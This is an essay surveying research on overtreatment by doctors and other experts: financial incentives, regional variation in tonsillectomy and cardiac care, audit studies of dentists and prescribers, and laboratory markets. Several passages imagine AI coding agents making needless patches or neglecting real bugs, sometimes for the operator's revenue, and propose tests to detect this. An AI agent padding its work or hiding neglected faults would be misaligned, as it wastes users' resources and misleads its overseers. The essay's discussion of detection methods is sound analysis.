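If doctors exploit patients' lack of medical knowledge, they should be less able to do so with patients who are doctors. Johnson and Rehavi (2015), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, compared mothers who were physicians with similar mothers who were not. The physicians were about 10% less likely to have a caesarean, and their choice of hospital or obstetrician explained only a quarter of that gap.

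Johnson and Rehavi also compared California hospitals where obstetricians had different financial incentives. The paper's abstract reports that these incentives had little effect on caesareans among mothers who were physicians but a large effect among other mothers. Physicians may have fewer caesareans because they dislike surgery more or are healthier, but a general dislike of surgery would not explain this pattern. The physicians also had better health outcomes, which suggests that at least some of the caesareans they avoided were unnecessary.

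How much doctors respond to fees also depends on what the patient pays. *Physicians as Persuaders* (2026) uses insurance claims from Chinese hospitals, where both doctors' fees and the patient's share of the bill varied at random. When the fee for a service rose, doctors responded less if patients paid a larger share of the cost. The explanation is that patients who pay more are more skeptical, so a doctor who wants them to follow her advice has to stay closer to what they need. Good insurance weakens this constraint by making patients less skeptical.

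### When the cardiologist can do the procedure herself

All these studies examine a change in the doctor's income or in the patient's ability to resist the doctor's recommendation. Afendulis and Kessler's *Tradeoffs from Integrating Diagnosis and Treatment in Markets for Health Care* (2007) comes closest to testing the joint role itself, because it compares doctors who can perform the treatment they recommend with doctors who cannot. The patients were older Americans on Medicare with coronary artery disease, a narrowing or blockage of the arteries that supply the heart.

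To find a blockage, a cardiologist passes a catheter, a thin tube, into the patient's arteries, injects dye and looks at the images. According to *Vertical Integration and Treatment Choices* (Heebsh, 2020), about two-thirds of patients then receive only drugs, most of the others have an angioplasty, and the rest have bypass surgery. In an angioplasty, the doctor widens the artery with a small balloon and often leaves a stent, a tube that holds it open.

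An interventional cardiologist can perform the angioplasty herself, often during the same procedure as the diagnosis, much like the dentist who finds a cavity and fills it. A cardiologist without that training has to refer the patient to someone else. Professional guidelines call for individual judgment, which leaves both cardiologists room to recommend more or less treatment.

Sicker people may go to interventional cardiologists in the first place, so comparing the two groups' patients directly would be misleading. Afendulis and Kessler therefore used geographic differences to predict which kind of cardiologist would diagnose a patient, and then related treatment, spending and health to that prediction.

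Patients whose cardiologist could perform the procedure were more likely to have an angioplasty. Their care also cost more overall, but their health outcomes were similar. Afendulis and Kessler divide this overall result into three parts:

- Interventional cardiologists were better at deciding which patients should have an invasive procedure. This alone reduced spending and improved health.
- They spent more on patients who received the same type of treatment.
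- They provided poorer care to patients who did not have a procedure, which made those patients' outcomes worse.

The joint role therefore brought a benefit that the standard model leaves out because it assumes every diagnosis is correct. A doctor who performs angioplasties may know better which patients will gain from one. Taking the decision away from her could lose that knowledge, and patients' average health might not improve.

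The study does not show why these cardiologists did more angioplasties. They earned money from the procedure, but they had also trained for years to perform it and may have believed in it more. This would count as induced demand only if they recommended the procedure against their own judgment. Comparing an AI agent that fixes bugs with one that only diagnoses them could likewise fail to separate the effect of the operator's revenue from the effect of training.

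Using geography invites the objection Fuchs faced, because areas with many interventional cardiologists may differ in other ways that affect treatment. The comparison may also be less informative today. Heebsh notes that the vast majority of American cardiologists are now interventional, so those who only diagnose may be unusual.

Randomized trials help explain why more angioplasties need not mean better health. In a trial that NEJM Clinician describes, about 19% of patients with stable disease died or had a heart attack over a median of 4.6 years, whether or not they had an angioplasty in addition to drugs. After one year, 66% of the angioplasty patients were free of chest pain, compared with 58% of those treated with drugs alone, but by five years the gap had almost closed. A later trial called ISCHEMIA also found no overall reduction in cardiovascular events from starting with invasive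 treatment (Pracoń, Spertus and colleagues, *Factors Associated With Coronary Angiography Performed Within 6 Months of Randomization*, 2024). These results apply to stable disease and not to a heart attack in progress.

### When diagnosis and treatment share an employer

Heebsh studied a different arrangement, in which one doctor judges the need for surgery and another operates. Cardiologists do not perform bypass surgery, but some work in the same practice as heart surgeons, and the practice earns money from the operation. American law generally bars doctors from referring patients to businesses in which they have a financial interest, but it exempts genuine employment. An employer can still share profits with its cardiologists or pressure those who refer too many patients elsewhere.

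The data cover Medicare patients from 2008 to 2012. A 2010 change in Medicare payments made it more profitable for cardiologists to join larger organizations, and Heebsh used this change to separate the effect of joining from differences between cardiologists who joined and those who didn't. Patients of cardiologists who shared a practice with surgeons were 7.7% more likely to have an invasive treatment, and their medical spending over the next 180 days was 7.8% higher. Their risk of dying in that period was 18.7% (0.83 percentage points) higher.

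The risks of surgery do not seem to explain the increase in deaths, because outcomes were worse even among patients who had the same type of treatment. Heebsh's evidence suggests that patients who received only drugs got poorer care, and Afendulis and Kessler also found a weakness in the care of this group. But the increase is very large for a change in who shares a practice. Heebsh could compare patients only on recorded characteristics, so sicker patients may have ended up with the integrated cardiologists for reasons that were not recorded.

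The increase in procedures is more plausible, and it fits the theory that splitting the tasks does little if one business still profits from both. But the effect may depend on the field. Heebsh cites a 2018 study of orthopedists by Brot-Goldberg and de Vaan, in which patients referred within their doctor's practice received less care overall, although steering by the practice accounted for about half of those referrals.

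### When more treatment prolongs life

Doctors who provide more treatment for financial reasons may still be giving patients care they need. The best example is Medicare's 2005 cut to payments for chemotherapy. Jacobson, Chang and colleagues (2013), in *Physician Agency and Competition*, found that the cut greatly reduced doctors' profit margins, and that doctors responded by giving more chemotherapy and changing the mix of drugs, especially in states where margins fell more. On these results alone, the doctors seem to have made up for lost income at their patients' expense, like Yip's heart surgeons.

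But in the version of the study published in 2017, Jacobson and colleagues estimate that the additional treatment extended median life expectancy for people with lung cancer by about 18%. They explain that a change in incentives can lead doctors to provide more care either by persuading patients to accept ineffective treatment or by no longer withholding effective treatment. The longer survival suggests that before the cut, some patients who would have benefited from chemotherapy were not getting it. Survival is not all that matters to a patient, however, since chemotherapy can also make the remaining months harder.

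Fuchs pointed out in 1978 that doctors can push demand above the level that is best for patients, but can also push it below that level, for example when they have too much work. In that case, more treatment corrects an earlier shortage.

Higher fees can improve patients' access to care and their health. Alexander and Schnell, in *The Impacts of Physician Payments on Patient Access, Use, and Health*, studied large increases in what Medicaid paid for new patients' visits. Doctors turned away fewer Medicaid patients. Medicaid patients made more visits and reported better health, and their children missed less school.

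In both cases, researchers had to measure patients' health to tell that the additional care was useful. A count of treatments would have looked the same if the care had been useless. Similarly, if an agent submits more patches after its operator changes the price, someone has to check whether the code needed them. The number of patches alone does not show whether the agent has started making needless changes or has stopped ignoring real bugs.

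## What regional differences in treatment rates show

Researchers can find signs of needless treatment without examining patients, by comparing how often doctors treat similar people in neighbouring places. They began with tonsillectomy, the removal of the tonsils, once among the most common operations on children. Hansard (1946), the record of the British Parliament, gives 88,919 operations on schoolchildren for chronic tonsillitis and adenoids in England and Wales in 1938. That year J. Alison Glover, a British medical official, published a comparison of school districts. *Sociodemographic associations of geographic variation in paediatric tonsillectomy and adenoidectomy* names him as the first to observe that rates differed between districts. Glover found no link between a district's rate and its poverty, overcrowding, housing or climate. He concluded that the only remaining explanation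 was that doctors disagreed about when to operate.

Wennberg and Gittelsohn (1973), in *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery*, found the same thing in Vermont, a small and mostly rural American state. Annual tonsillectomies per 10,000 people ranged from 13 to 151 across its 13 hospital districts. Kent Stater's newspaper column *Discovering the epidemic of overtreatment* compares two of the towns and reports that children in Morrisville were more than ten times as likely to have their tonsils removed as children in Middlebury. The same district could have a high rate of one operation and a low rate of another, which is hard to explain by generally sicker residents or generally greedier surgeons.

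According to *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care*, a history of this research, the researchers had expected to find places with too little care but concluded that too much care was just as likely. Dartmouth Medicine reports that Wennberg later calculated that tonsillectomies in Maine cost 85 cents per resident in areas where few children had them and $4.55 where many did. It also reports that three patients in the two states died after the operation over a few years.

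### How to compute a small-area rate

Researchers draw areas around the hospitals that people use, then count operations on each area's residents, wherever the operations take place. This keeps outsiders who travel to a town's hospital from inflating the town's surgery rate, which was a problem in Fuchs's study of surgeons.

The count also has to allow for age. Suppose surgeons across a state remove the tonsils of 1.5% of children and 0.1% of adults each year. A town with 3,000 children and 7,000 adults would be expected to have 45 + 7 = 52 operations a year. If its residents have 104, the town's rate is twice the rate expected for its age mix.

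Chance is easy to rule out in this case. When 52 operations are expected, luck alone would usually produce between 38 and 66. In a village where only 4 are expected, anything from 1 to 8 would be unremarkable, so a doubled rate means little. To measure variation across many areas, researchers often use the *systematic component of variation*, which *Regional and gender variations in appendicectomy* describes as the international standard. With *O* for the observed number of operations in an area and *E* for the expected number, it is the average over all areas of

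(*O* − *E*)²/*E*² − 1/*E*

The first term is the squared proportional gap between observed and expected values. The second is the average squared gap that chance alone would produce. If areas differ only by chance, the measure is near zero.

Illness and patients' wishes are harder to exclude. Vermont's uniform population makes them less likely explanations, but Morrisville's children could still have had worse throats. *Indications for tonsillectomy stratified by the level of evidence* describes an older exercise in New York that is relevant to this possibility. Of 1,000 schoolchildren aged about 11, 61% had already had their tonsils out. School doctors examined the rest and selected those they thought needed the operation. Other doctors then examined the children who had been passed as healthy, and so on for three rounds. At the end, only 65 children had neither had the operation nor been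 told to have it, so doctors had recommended it for an average of roughly 45% of the remaining children in each round.

The doctors seem to have expected a certain share of any group to need surgery. If they had been detecting diseased tonsils, they should have found very few in the second and third rounds. School doctors who only examined children presumably gained no fee from recommending surgery.

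### Following patients who move

Medical records cannot fully settle whether patients in one region are sicker than those in another, because doctors in high-treatment regions also order more tests and record more diagnoses, which makes their patients look sicker. Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams avoided this problem in *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care* (2016) by following about half a million older Americans on Medicare who moved between regions. Moving changes a patient's doctors and hospitals but not her illnesses or her attitude to treatment.

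When patients moved to a new region, the amount of care they received shifted about halfway to the new region's level in the year of the move and then stayed there. It would have stayed at the old region's level if patients accounted for all of the difference between regions, and shifted fully and immediately if places did. In the full model, patients account for 47% of the gap between high- and low-use regions and places account for the other 53%.

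In 2010 Medicare spent $14,423 per person in Miami and $7,819 in Minneapolis. If that gap came entirely from differences in the amount of care, a typical Miami patient who moved to Minneapolis would then receive about $10,400 worth of care a year.

The method would overstate the effect of place if people who suddenly fell ill tended to move to high-treatment regions. Finkelstein and colleagues did find that movers' care was already changing before they moved, but only slightly.

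The patients' share also ranges from 9% to 71% depending on the kind of care. It is large for preventive care and emergency visits, which patients often decide on themselves, and small for scans, tests and hospital stays. The pattern can differ in other countries. In Hungary, according to *Geographic and Socioeconomic Variation in Healthcare*, places account for 68% of the variation in outpatient spending but almost none of the variation in hospital stays.

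### Following doctors who move

"Place" in this study covers everything a patient leaves behind when she moves, including her doctors' opinions, how they are paid and what equipment the hospital owns. Molitor (2018), in *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, separated the doctor's influence from that of the surroundings by following cardiologists who moved. He studied whether heart attack patients received a catheter examination within two days, the usual first step towards invasive treatment, or only drugs at first.

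About 3,000 cardiologists moved to a new region between 1998 and 2012. A cardiologist's own catheter rate changed by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points for each point of difference between the new region's rate and the old one's. This change happened within the first year, and the rate then stayed level. For example, a doctor who moved from a region at 40% to one at 50% would go up by 6 to 8 points. On this evidence, surroundings explain 60–80% of the regional differences in how cardiologists treat heart attacks, and differences between the doctors themselves explain the rest.

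Missing equipment does not seem to be the main reason, since Molitor found much the same result among hospitals that all had a catheter laboratory. The speed of the change is also evidence against gradual learning. Colleagues' expectations or financial pressure from a new employer could produce a change that fast.

Heart attacks may be unusual, however. In *Geographic Variation in Healthcare Utilization*, Badinski, Finkelstein and colleagues (2024) followed patients and doctors who moved, across all specialties. They attribute about half of the regional variation to patients, at least a third to doctors and less than 15% to the rest of the surroundings. Part of the doctors' share arises because some regions have more specialists. Differences in style between doctors of the same specialty account for about a fifth of all regional variation. For cardiologists alone, Badinski and colleagues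 find, as Molitor did, that the surroundings matter more.

### Asking doctors what they would do

Studies of movers show whose behaviour differs between regions, but not why. Cutler, Skinner and colleagues (2019) studied the reasons directly in *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences* by asking cardiologists and primary care doctors how they would treat patients described in written cases.

One case, given only to the cardiologists, described a 75-year-old man with the most severe class of heart failure who was already taking the best available drugs. Guidelines advised against giving such patients an implanted defibrillator, a device that shocks the heart back into rhythm, but 62% of the cardiologists said they would recommend one at least most of the time. The guidelines also called for discussing palliative care, which aims at comfort, but only 29% said they would usually raise it.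 Medicare refused to pay for defibrillators in patients like this one, so fees are unlikely to explain the recommendations.

Cutler and colleagues call doctors "cowboys" if they consistently recommended intensive treatment beyond the guidelines and "comforters" if they consistently raised palliative care. About a quarter of the doctors were cowboys, and both types clustered in particular regions more than expected by chance. Across 74 regions, the proportions of cowboys and comforters, together with how often doctors called patients back for routine visits, explained over 60% of the variation in spending in the last two years of life. Patients' wishes, measured in a separate survey, explained 20% on their own.

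| Study | What varies | Patients | Doctors | Other surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finkelstein and colleagues | All Medicare care | 47% | 53%, with surroundings | Included with doctors |
| Badinski and colleagues | All Medicare care | About half | At least a third | Under 15% |
| Molitor | Early catheter use after heart attacks | Not estimated | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Cutler and colleagues | Spending at the end of life | 20%, taken alone | Over 60%, taken alone | Not estimated |

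The last row shows how well two surveys predict spending, and the predictions can overlap, so it can't be compared with the other rows. It is also based on a handful of doctors in each region.

Heart attack patients in regions with more cowboys were no more likely to survive the year, so greater skill probably does not justify these doctors' heavier use of intensive treatment. Cutler and colleagues suggest that they overestimate what treatment achieves. They may not learn otherwise from experience, because a doctor gets the credit if the patient improves and can say she did everything possible if he does not.

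High spending in a region does not prove that its doctors are wrong. In *Re-Examining Geographic Variation in Health and Health Care*, Finkelstein and Gentzkow (2026) used people who moved to compare each region's effect on spending with its effect on how long people live after 65. Regions that raised spending did not lengthen lives. The additional care may have been useless, or hospitals in high-spending regions may have gotten less health out of each dollar. If the hospitals are the problem, cutting care in a high-spending region such as Miami could hurt patients.

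### Would removing the stake change these doctors?

Much of the variation seems to come from sincere disagreement about what works. A surgeon who overrates an operation will still recommend it if she is on a salary or if a colleague performs it. In the survey by Cutler and colleagues, only 9% of doctors said that their practice's finances had sometimes led them to intervene. Doctors may be reluctant to admit this, but regional differences are also large where they have less to gain from each procedure, as in Britain, Canada and the American health system for military veterans. *Variation in Physician Practice Styles within and across Emergency Departments* reports that caesarean rates among American obstetricians vary twice as much within regions as between them, so doctors working under broadly similar conditions still disagree.

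Payment may itself have shaped the beliefs. A well-paid operation attracts surgeons, who then train in it, perform it often and remember the patients who recovered. Finkelstein and colleagues found that places with a larger share of for-profit hospitals raised the use of care more. Doctors in very small practices were also more likely to be cowboys. Cutler and colleagues accept that payment changes behaviour, as the studies of fees and lost income show, but say they cannot tell where the beliefs come from. Johnson notes that many people blame regional differences on induced demand, though nobody has tested this rigorously.

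If payment does shape doctors' beliefs, removing the financial stake could still help, but slowly, because doctors who learned to favour an operation when it paid well would keep recommending it until they retired or changed their minds. A payment reform might work faster if it changed what staff across a whole hospital regarded as normal, since Molitor found that doctors adjust at once to new surroundings.

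### What happens when one model decides everywhere

These studies cover only doctors, so we can only infer what they imply for AI agents. Tonsillectomy came under suspicion because many doctors had decided independently and reached different answers. Rates of 13 and 151 per 10,000 could hardly both be right for such similar towns, whatever the right rate was.

If thousands of companies use agents built on the same model, this warning may never appear. Suppose the model writes patches for 40% of the bug reports that need no change. Every company would then have a similar rate of needless patches, so comparing companies would not reveal the problem. Some differences would remain because companies write different instructions and set different thresholds, but those would reveal little about the shared error. Doctors can share a mistake too. If every Vermont surgeon had operated at Morrisville's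 rate, Wennberg and Gittelsohn would have found nothing odd. A shared mistake is much more likely with a single model, although retraining that model once can correct the mistake everywhere.

The simplest way for operators to create the missing contrast is to give the same bug reports to several models and compare how often each one decides to change the code. This is a cleaner test than comparing towns because every model gets identical cases, so there is no need to adjust for how sick the patients are. The test is weaker when the models agree, because models with similar training may share a bias toward acting.

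Comparing versions of one model can show when its threshold for intervening has changed. An operator could run an old and a new version on the same 1,000 archived reports. If the old version patches 600 and the new one 750, the new version may be finding more real faults or making more unnecessary patches. Engineers can find out by checking the reports on which the versions disagree, which takes far less work than checking all 1,000. But this comparison would not reveal a bias that both versions share.

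An operator would have to withhold some patches at random to learn whether they do any good. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 patches for minor bugs, and the operator holds back 500 of them for a month. Users report the problem again in 40% of the withheld cases and 10% of the patched ones. The patches prevented a repeat complaint about 30% of the time, give or take 4 percentage points. Some of the other 70% were still useful, since some users give up complaining and some faults take longer than a month to reappear. But an operator that had assumed nearly every patch was necessary would have good reason to reconsider.

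Random withholding can expose a mistake that every model makes, because it does not depend on disagreement between models. However, it makes some users wait longer for a repair they need, and operators should not use it for security holes or faults that destroy data. It also misses undertreatment, because it tests only cases in which the agent chose to act. To find neglected bugs, the operator would need to have engineers investigate a random sample of the reports that the agent closed without a change, starting from the beginning and without seeing the agent's explanation.

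## Experiments with human experts

Studies of real patients seldom establish who needed treatment. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the case themselves, so they know the right answer in advance. Some send a healthy or mildly ill actor to working doctors, in what economists call an audit study. Others pay students to play experts and clients in a laboratory.

### A tooth that needed no filling

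For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2017), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent one man to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the Swiss canton of Zurich. He had a spot of decay between two teeth, but it had not gone deeper than the enamel. Swiss guidelines advise against filling such a spot, and four dentists who helped with the study independently agreed that he should brush well and have it checked in a year. He showed every dentist the same X-ray. A second X-ray after the last visit confirmed that the decay had not advanced.

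Fifty of the 180 dentists (28%) recommended at least one filling. Their estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs, about $550, and adults in Switzerland pay nearly all such bills themselves. These dentists each proposed one to six fillings, and together they named at least 13 different teeth. If they had simply been more cautious than the guidelines, most of them would have picked the same spot. The man also had two even smaller spots of decay and a harmless shadow under an old filling, but these are too few to explain 13 teeth.

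In half of the visits, the man wore an expensive suit and watch and said he worked as a translator at a bank. In the other half, he wore cheap clothes and said he was a student on an internship. In half of the visits of each type, he also mentioned that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists give free advice and was waiting for a reply.

| Patient's appearance | Ordinary visit | Patient expects a second opinion |
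|---|---|---|
| Cheap clothes | 17 of 45 (38%) | 12 of 45 (27%) |
| Expensive clothes | 9 of 45 (20%) | 12 of 45 (27%) |

On ordinary visits, dentists recommended needless fillings more often when the patient looked poorer, although a richer patient could more easily have paid. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that dentists may feel closer to patients of their own class, or hope to keep a wealthy patient for years. The difference is statistically significant once the researchers adjust for features of the practice, but it amounts to only eight visits, so I would not rely on it much.

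Expecting a second opinion made little difference. Overall, 29% of dentists recommended a filling on ordinary visits and 27% when the man mentioned the website. On visits when he looked poorer, the rate fell from 38% to 27% if he mentioned the website, but that drop could easily be chance. Dentists may have assumed they could defend a filling against someone who had seen only the X-ray. The website also couldn't take the work away from them, since it offered only advice.

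Dentists' idle time mattered more. Those who recommended a filling could offer an appointment within 6.2 working days on average, compared with 9.8 for the others. Practice owners, who keep the profit, were about 16 percentage points more likely to overtreat than employed dentists, who often earn a fixed income, but the evidence for this difference is weak. The number of dentists nearby had no significant effect, which is a problem for studies like Fuchs's that use the local supply of doctors to judge how short of work they are.

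Some of these dentists may have made honest mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues chose an easy case to make this unlikely, and they point out that mistakes alone would not depend on the patient's clothes. But clothes could also affect a sincere judgement. One dentist advising the study suggested that colleagues might fill a poorer patient's tooth early because they doubted he would come back for check-ups. Less skilled dentists may also attract fewer patients, which would link short waits to needless fillings even if no dentist was recommending treatment to get more work.

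The study could measure only overtreatment. To test for undertreatment in the same way, the researchers would have had to leave a patient without care he needed.

### What the client knows and where he buys

A client who knows something about the right treatment can sometimes protect himself. Gottschalk and colleagues describe an audit study in which Janet Currie and co-authors trained students to report identical flu-like symptoms to doctors in Chinese hospitals. The doctors received a commission on drugs that patients bought at the hospital pharmacy. They prescribed antibiotics to 64% of the students who only reported the symptoms, but to 39% of those who also showed that they knew about antibiotic misuse.

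This warning worked much better than the Swiss patient's mention of a website, probably because the advice against antibiotics applies to anyone with a simple flu, so a patient can learn it beforehand. Whether a tooth needs filling depends on that tooth, and most bug reports are more like this, because a program's owner can't tell from a general rule whether a particular complaint points to a fault.

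Lu (2014) directly varied whether doctors stood to profit from their prescriptions. In hospitals in Beijing, testers asked for drugs on behalf of a family member, who was insured in some visits and uninsured in others. They also told some doctors, chosen at random, that the family would buy the drugs at the hospital, which meant the doctor would profit. Doctors wrote more expensive prescriptions for insured patients, but only when they stood to earn from the sale. In this case, separating the prescriber from the seller's profit removed one kind of excess, though the remaining prescriptions were not necessarily all needed.

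Insurance has a similar effect on repairs. Gottschalk and colleagues cite a field experiment by Kerschbamer and others in which computer repair shops charged significantly more when the customer was insured. Dulleck and colleagues mention an estimate from a US Department of Transportation survey that more than half of car repairs are unnecessary. This figure is much less reliable than the Swiss one because nobody had established beforehand what each car needed.

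Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues tested whether customers could get a better deal on a computer repair by showing the shop another expert's opinion. Shops that saw the second opinion were no more likely to repair the computer successfully, and they charged no less on average.

### A market in the laboratory

In field experiments, researchers can usually change only one or two conditions at a time. Dulleck and colleagues built a laboratory market so that they could change several. They recruited 936 students to play sellers and clients for 16 rounds, using the large and small treatments and the costs from the standard model. Participants earned about 14 euros on average.

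In the basic version, a computer paired each client with a random seller in every round. The researchers then imposed liability, verifiability, both or neither.

| Rule | Clients who bought | Undertreatment | Overtreatment | Overcharging | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 53% | 6% | 88% | 18% |
| Liability | 82% | Ruled out | 3% | 75% | 84% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 5% | Ruled out | 16% |
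| Both | 82% | Ruled out | 3% | Ruled out | 81% |

The undertreatment rate covers only clients with a big problem who bought, and the overtreatment rate covers only those with a small one.

In theory, either rule alone should have achieved all the possible gains. Liability came close, but verifiability did no better than having no rule, because of the prices sellers chose. They set the predicted equal markups only about 4% of the time. The most common choice was 8 for the large treatment and 6 for the small one. These prices look fair, because an honest seller and her client would each gain 3 on average. But the seller earns 4 on a small treatment and only 2 on a large one, so she has a reason to give everyone the small one.

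Clients were slow to see this. In the market with verifiability alone, they earned about 1.1 per round, less than the 1.6 they would have received by never buying. Sellers also differed a great deal in honesty. In that market, 39% of them always supplied the small treatment, while 16% always supplied what the client needed, even when it cost them money.

The low rates of overtreatment are not reassuring, because sellers rarely chose prices that rewarded it. When the large treatment was priced at 8, overtreatment was zero if the small one was priced at 7 or 8, but 38% if the small one was priced at 4, where the seller earns 2 from either treatment. Across all equal-markup prices under verifiability, sellers overtreated 40% of the clients with small problems. Such prices were rare, so the figure is uncertain, but it contradicts the model's assumption that an expert with nothing to gain from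 overtreating will provide the right treatment.

In other versions, clients could choose among four sellers, recognise sellers they had dealt with before, or both. With neither liability nor verifiability, choice raised the share of clients who bought from 45% to 73%, but sellers undertreated 73% of those with a big problem. Under verifiability, choice and recognition together cut undertreatment from 60% to 36%, but overtreatment rose from 5% to 19%. The market then achieved 46% of the possible gains, far less than with liability alone.

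Liability was unusually strong in this experiment because the computer prevented sellers from undertreating. Outside the laboratory, a client has to notice that the problem persists and make the seller fix it. A software company could require an operator to fix any bugs its agent leaves behind. But this requirement would not stop the agent from patching sound code, since the program would still work.

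### Splitting the roles in the laboratory

Greiner, Zhang and Tang (2017), in *Separation of prescription and treatment in health care markets*, tested the effect of having different physicians prescribe and treat. When the same physician diagnosed and treated, they observed a good deal of overtreatment and a smaller amount of undertreatment, which their theory had not predicted. They then required a different physician to diagnose and prescribe without charge. Overtreatment fell, but undertreatment became more common and offset part of the benefit.

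The results were worse when the two physicians could each set a price. Together they often charged more than the patient could expect to gain, so patients stayed away and the market became less efficient. With the numbers from the standard model, for example, a patient will pay at most 8.4 for a guaranteed solution. If the diagnosing physician charges 3 and the treating physician charges an average of 6, neither price looks excessive, but the total is 9 and the patient stays away.

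Separation therefore worked best when the diagnosing physician did not set a price, but in practice somebody has to pay for the diagnosis. Undertreatment also increased, which suggests that an independent judge may reject necessary work as well as unnecessary work.

A second opinion is a milder form of separation, because the first expert can still do the work if the client accepts the recommendation. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016) found in *Second opinions in markets for expert services* that overtreatment fell significantly when clients could pay for a second opinion. When second opinions were cheaper, clients sought more of them, but overtreatment did not fall further. Market efficiency improved only when second opinions were cheap, because the savings on treatment then exceeded the cost of the extra visits.

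The Swiss dentists and the computer repair shops did not respond in this way to a second opinion. One difference is that experts in the laboratory risked losing the job to a competitor, while the Swiss website could not treat patients. An AI agent that only comments on another agent's patches may have similarly little effect on that agent's behavior.

A second opinion can still help a client avoid needless treatment, even if the first expert ignores it. Gottschalk and colleagues work out when it would be worth paying for one. Let *p* be the chance that a patient needs a filling before he sees anyone, *x* the chance that a dentist recommends one needlessly, *P* the price of treatment and *k* the cost of another diagnosis. Their condition, rearranged, is that a patient who has been told he needs a filling should ask again if

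*P* · (1 − *p*) · *x* · (1 − *x*) / (*p* + (1 − *p*) · *x*) > *k*

Suppose 20 of every 100 patients need a filling. Dentists recommend one to all 20, and also to 28% of the other 80, which is about 22 people. If those 42 patients each see a second dentist, who makes needless recommendations at the same rate, about 16 of them learn that they don't need a filling. This saves the 42 patients an average of about 203 francs each, more than the 93 francs that a diagnosis cost in the study. By this calculation, a second opinion is worthwhile as long as fewer than 47% of patients need a filling, or 32% if the extra visit also takes time worth 50 francs.

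The calculation assumes that the second dentist's mistakes are independent of the first's. If the second dentist repeated nine out of ten of the first one's needless recommendations, the average saving would drop to about 28 francs and the visit would not be worth its cost. The same problem arises when one AI agent checks another that runs on the same model.

### Doctors who pay for the drugs they give

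The South African doctors in *Overtreatment and benevolent provider moral hazard* (2022), by Lagarde and Blaauw, had a financial reason to give patients fewer drugs. About 40% of private primary care doctors in South Africa dispense drugs themselves and charge a flat fee that covers the consultation and the drugs, so every drug they dispense reduces their profit. The other 60% write prescriptions for independent pharmacies and neither gain nor lose when a patient buys more.

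Lagarde and Blaauw sent trained actors to 113 doctors in Johannesburg who dispense drugs. The actors were healthy adults in their early twenties who described the typical symptoms of viral bronchitis, an infection that clears up without treatment. Guidelines allow drugs that relieve the symptoms, such as painkillers and cough medicine, but no other drug is useful.

Each doctor saw two actors, about a week apart. One accepted whatever drugs the doctor supplied. The other waited until the doctor had settled on a treatment and then asked for a prescription to take to a pharmacy. In Johannesburg, this request took away the doctors' reason to hold back, whereas a similar request used by Currie's team in China had taken away doctors' reason to overtreat.

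Even when the doctors bore the cost, 99% of patients received at least one unnecessary drug and 71% received an antibiotic. The request for a prescription barely changed either figure, though the first could hardly have risen. The share of patients who received useless but harmless drugs, such as antihistamines, rose by 9 percentage points, which was borderline statistically significant.

The request did raise the value of the recommended drugs by 37%, from about 101 to 139 rand, and the patient's total cost by 17%. Because many doctors supplied the drugs themselves despite the request, these averages understate the effect of switching to a prescription. Lagarde and Blaauw estimate that a switch nearly doubles the value of the drugs, to about 194 rand. The doctors chose more branded products and fewer of the cheap generics they bought in bulk for their own patients, but they did not prescribe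 more drugs.

Some of the increase may have other causes. A doctor might have inferred from the request that the patient wanted better-looking drugs, or known that pharmacies rarely stock the cheapest ones. The doctors had also agreed to take part and knew that actors would visit at some point, although they reported suspicions about only a few visits.

Ignorance does not seem to explain most of the antibiotic prescriptions. In interviews and a written version of the case, 84% of the doctors identified a virus as the cause, and only 22% thought antibiotics would speed up recovery. But 57% expected that a patient who got no antibiotic would probably not come back, and 61% said other doctors would prescribe one. The doctors lost a little money on each antibiotic but may have feared losing the patient's future fees. Separating prescribing from selling does not remove the incentive to keep patients.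 An operator on a flat fee could face the same pressure if its customers expected a patch for every bug report and left when the agent made no change.

Lagarde and Blaauw conclude that separation may not solve overtreatment. But they compared separation with an unusual joint role in which the doctor loses money on treatment, so their experiment does not show that separation is useless. Doctors who profit from every drug, like those in the Chinese studies, might overtreat much less if they lost that profit.

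Other evidence suggests that some overuse does not depend on selling drugs. Lagarde and Blaauw report that overtreatment is common where doctors prescribe drugs and independent pharmacies sell them, and that a companion study found similar waste in South Africa's public clinics. Gottschalk and colleagues describe an audit study in India in which 70% of providers gave unnecessary treatment, which was widespread in both public and private care.

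### Medical students with an AI assistant

*Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (Wang, Wei and Xue, 2024) reports an early experiment that combined financial incentives with AI advice. Students at a medical school completed a prescription task under one of three pay schemes. Some received the same pay however much they prescribed, some earned more for each additional treatment, and some faced penalties. Within each scheme, some students had help from an AI system and others worked alone.

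This design can separate error from financial incentive, the two causes of overtreatment that matter most for AI agents. Students on flat pay gain nothing from an extra treatment, so any needless prescriptions they write must come from error, caution or habit. Comparing them with students paid per treatment isolates the effect of money. Comparing students with and without the AI system, under each pay scheme, tests whether advice can correct mistakes and whether it still helps when students earn more by ignoring it. The AI system only advised and the students made the decisions, so the experiment tests AI as a check on a human expert, not as an agent that both recommends and performs the treatment.

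## Reforms that split the roles

Governments have stopped doctors from selling the drugs they prescribe, banned them from sending patients to their own businesses, and required an outsider to approve treatment in advance. Some of these reforms changed what doctors did, but doctors found legal ways around others. A doctor who loses part of her income to a new law has years to find a way around it, and a much stronger reason to look than a student who spends an afternoon in a laboratory experiment.

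### Doctors who sold the drugs they prescribed

In Japan, the government sets the price that insurance pays for each drug. A doctor who sells drugs buys them from a wholesaler at a discount and keeps the difference. Suppose insurance pays 100 yen for a brand-name pill that the doctor bought for 80, and 50 yen for a generic that she bought for 35. She earns 20 yen on the brand-name pill and 15 on the generic, even though the generic has the larger percentage discount.

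Toshiaki Iizuka's *Experts' Agency Problems* (2007) examined how these markups affected prescriptions for high blood pressure, which doctors can treat with many similar drugs. The larger a drug's markup, the more likely doctors were to prescribe it, but they responded even more strongly to what the patient would pay. Iizuka's *Physician Agency and Adoption of Generic Pharmaceuticals* (2012) found that markups also influenced the choice between brand-name drugs and their generic versions.

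Japan paid doctors a fee for each prescription they sent to an outside pharmacy, but never forced them to stop selling drugs themselves. It raised the fee sharply in 1974. By the mid-2010s, outside pharmacies filled about 70% of prescriptions. The doctors who gave up selling drugs first may have been those who earned least from it, so comparing them with other doctors is weak evidence of what separation does.

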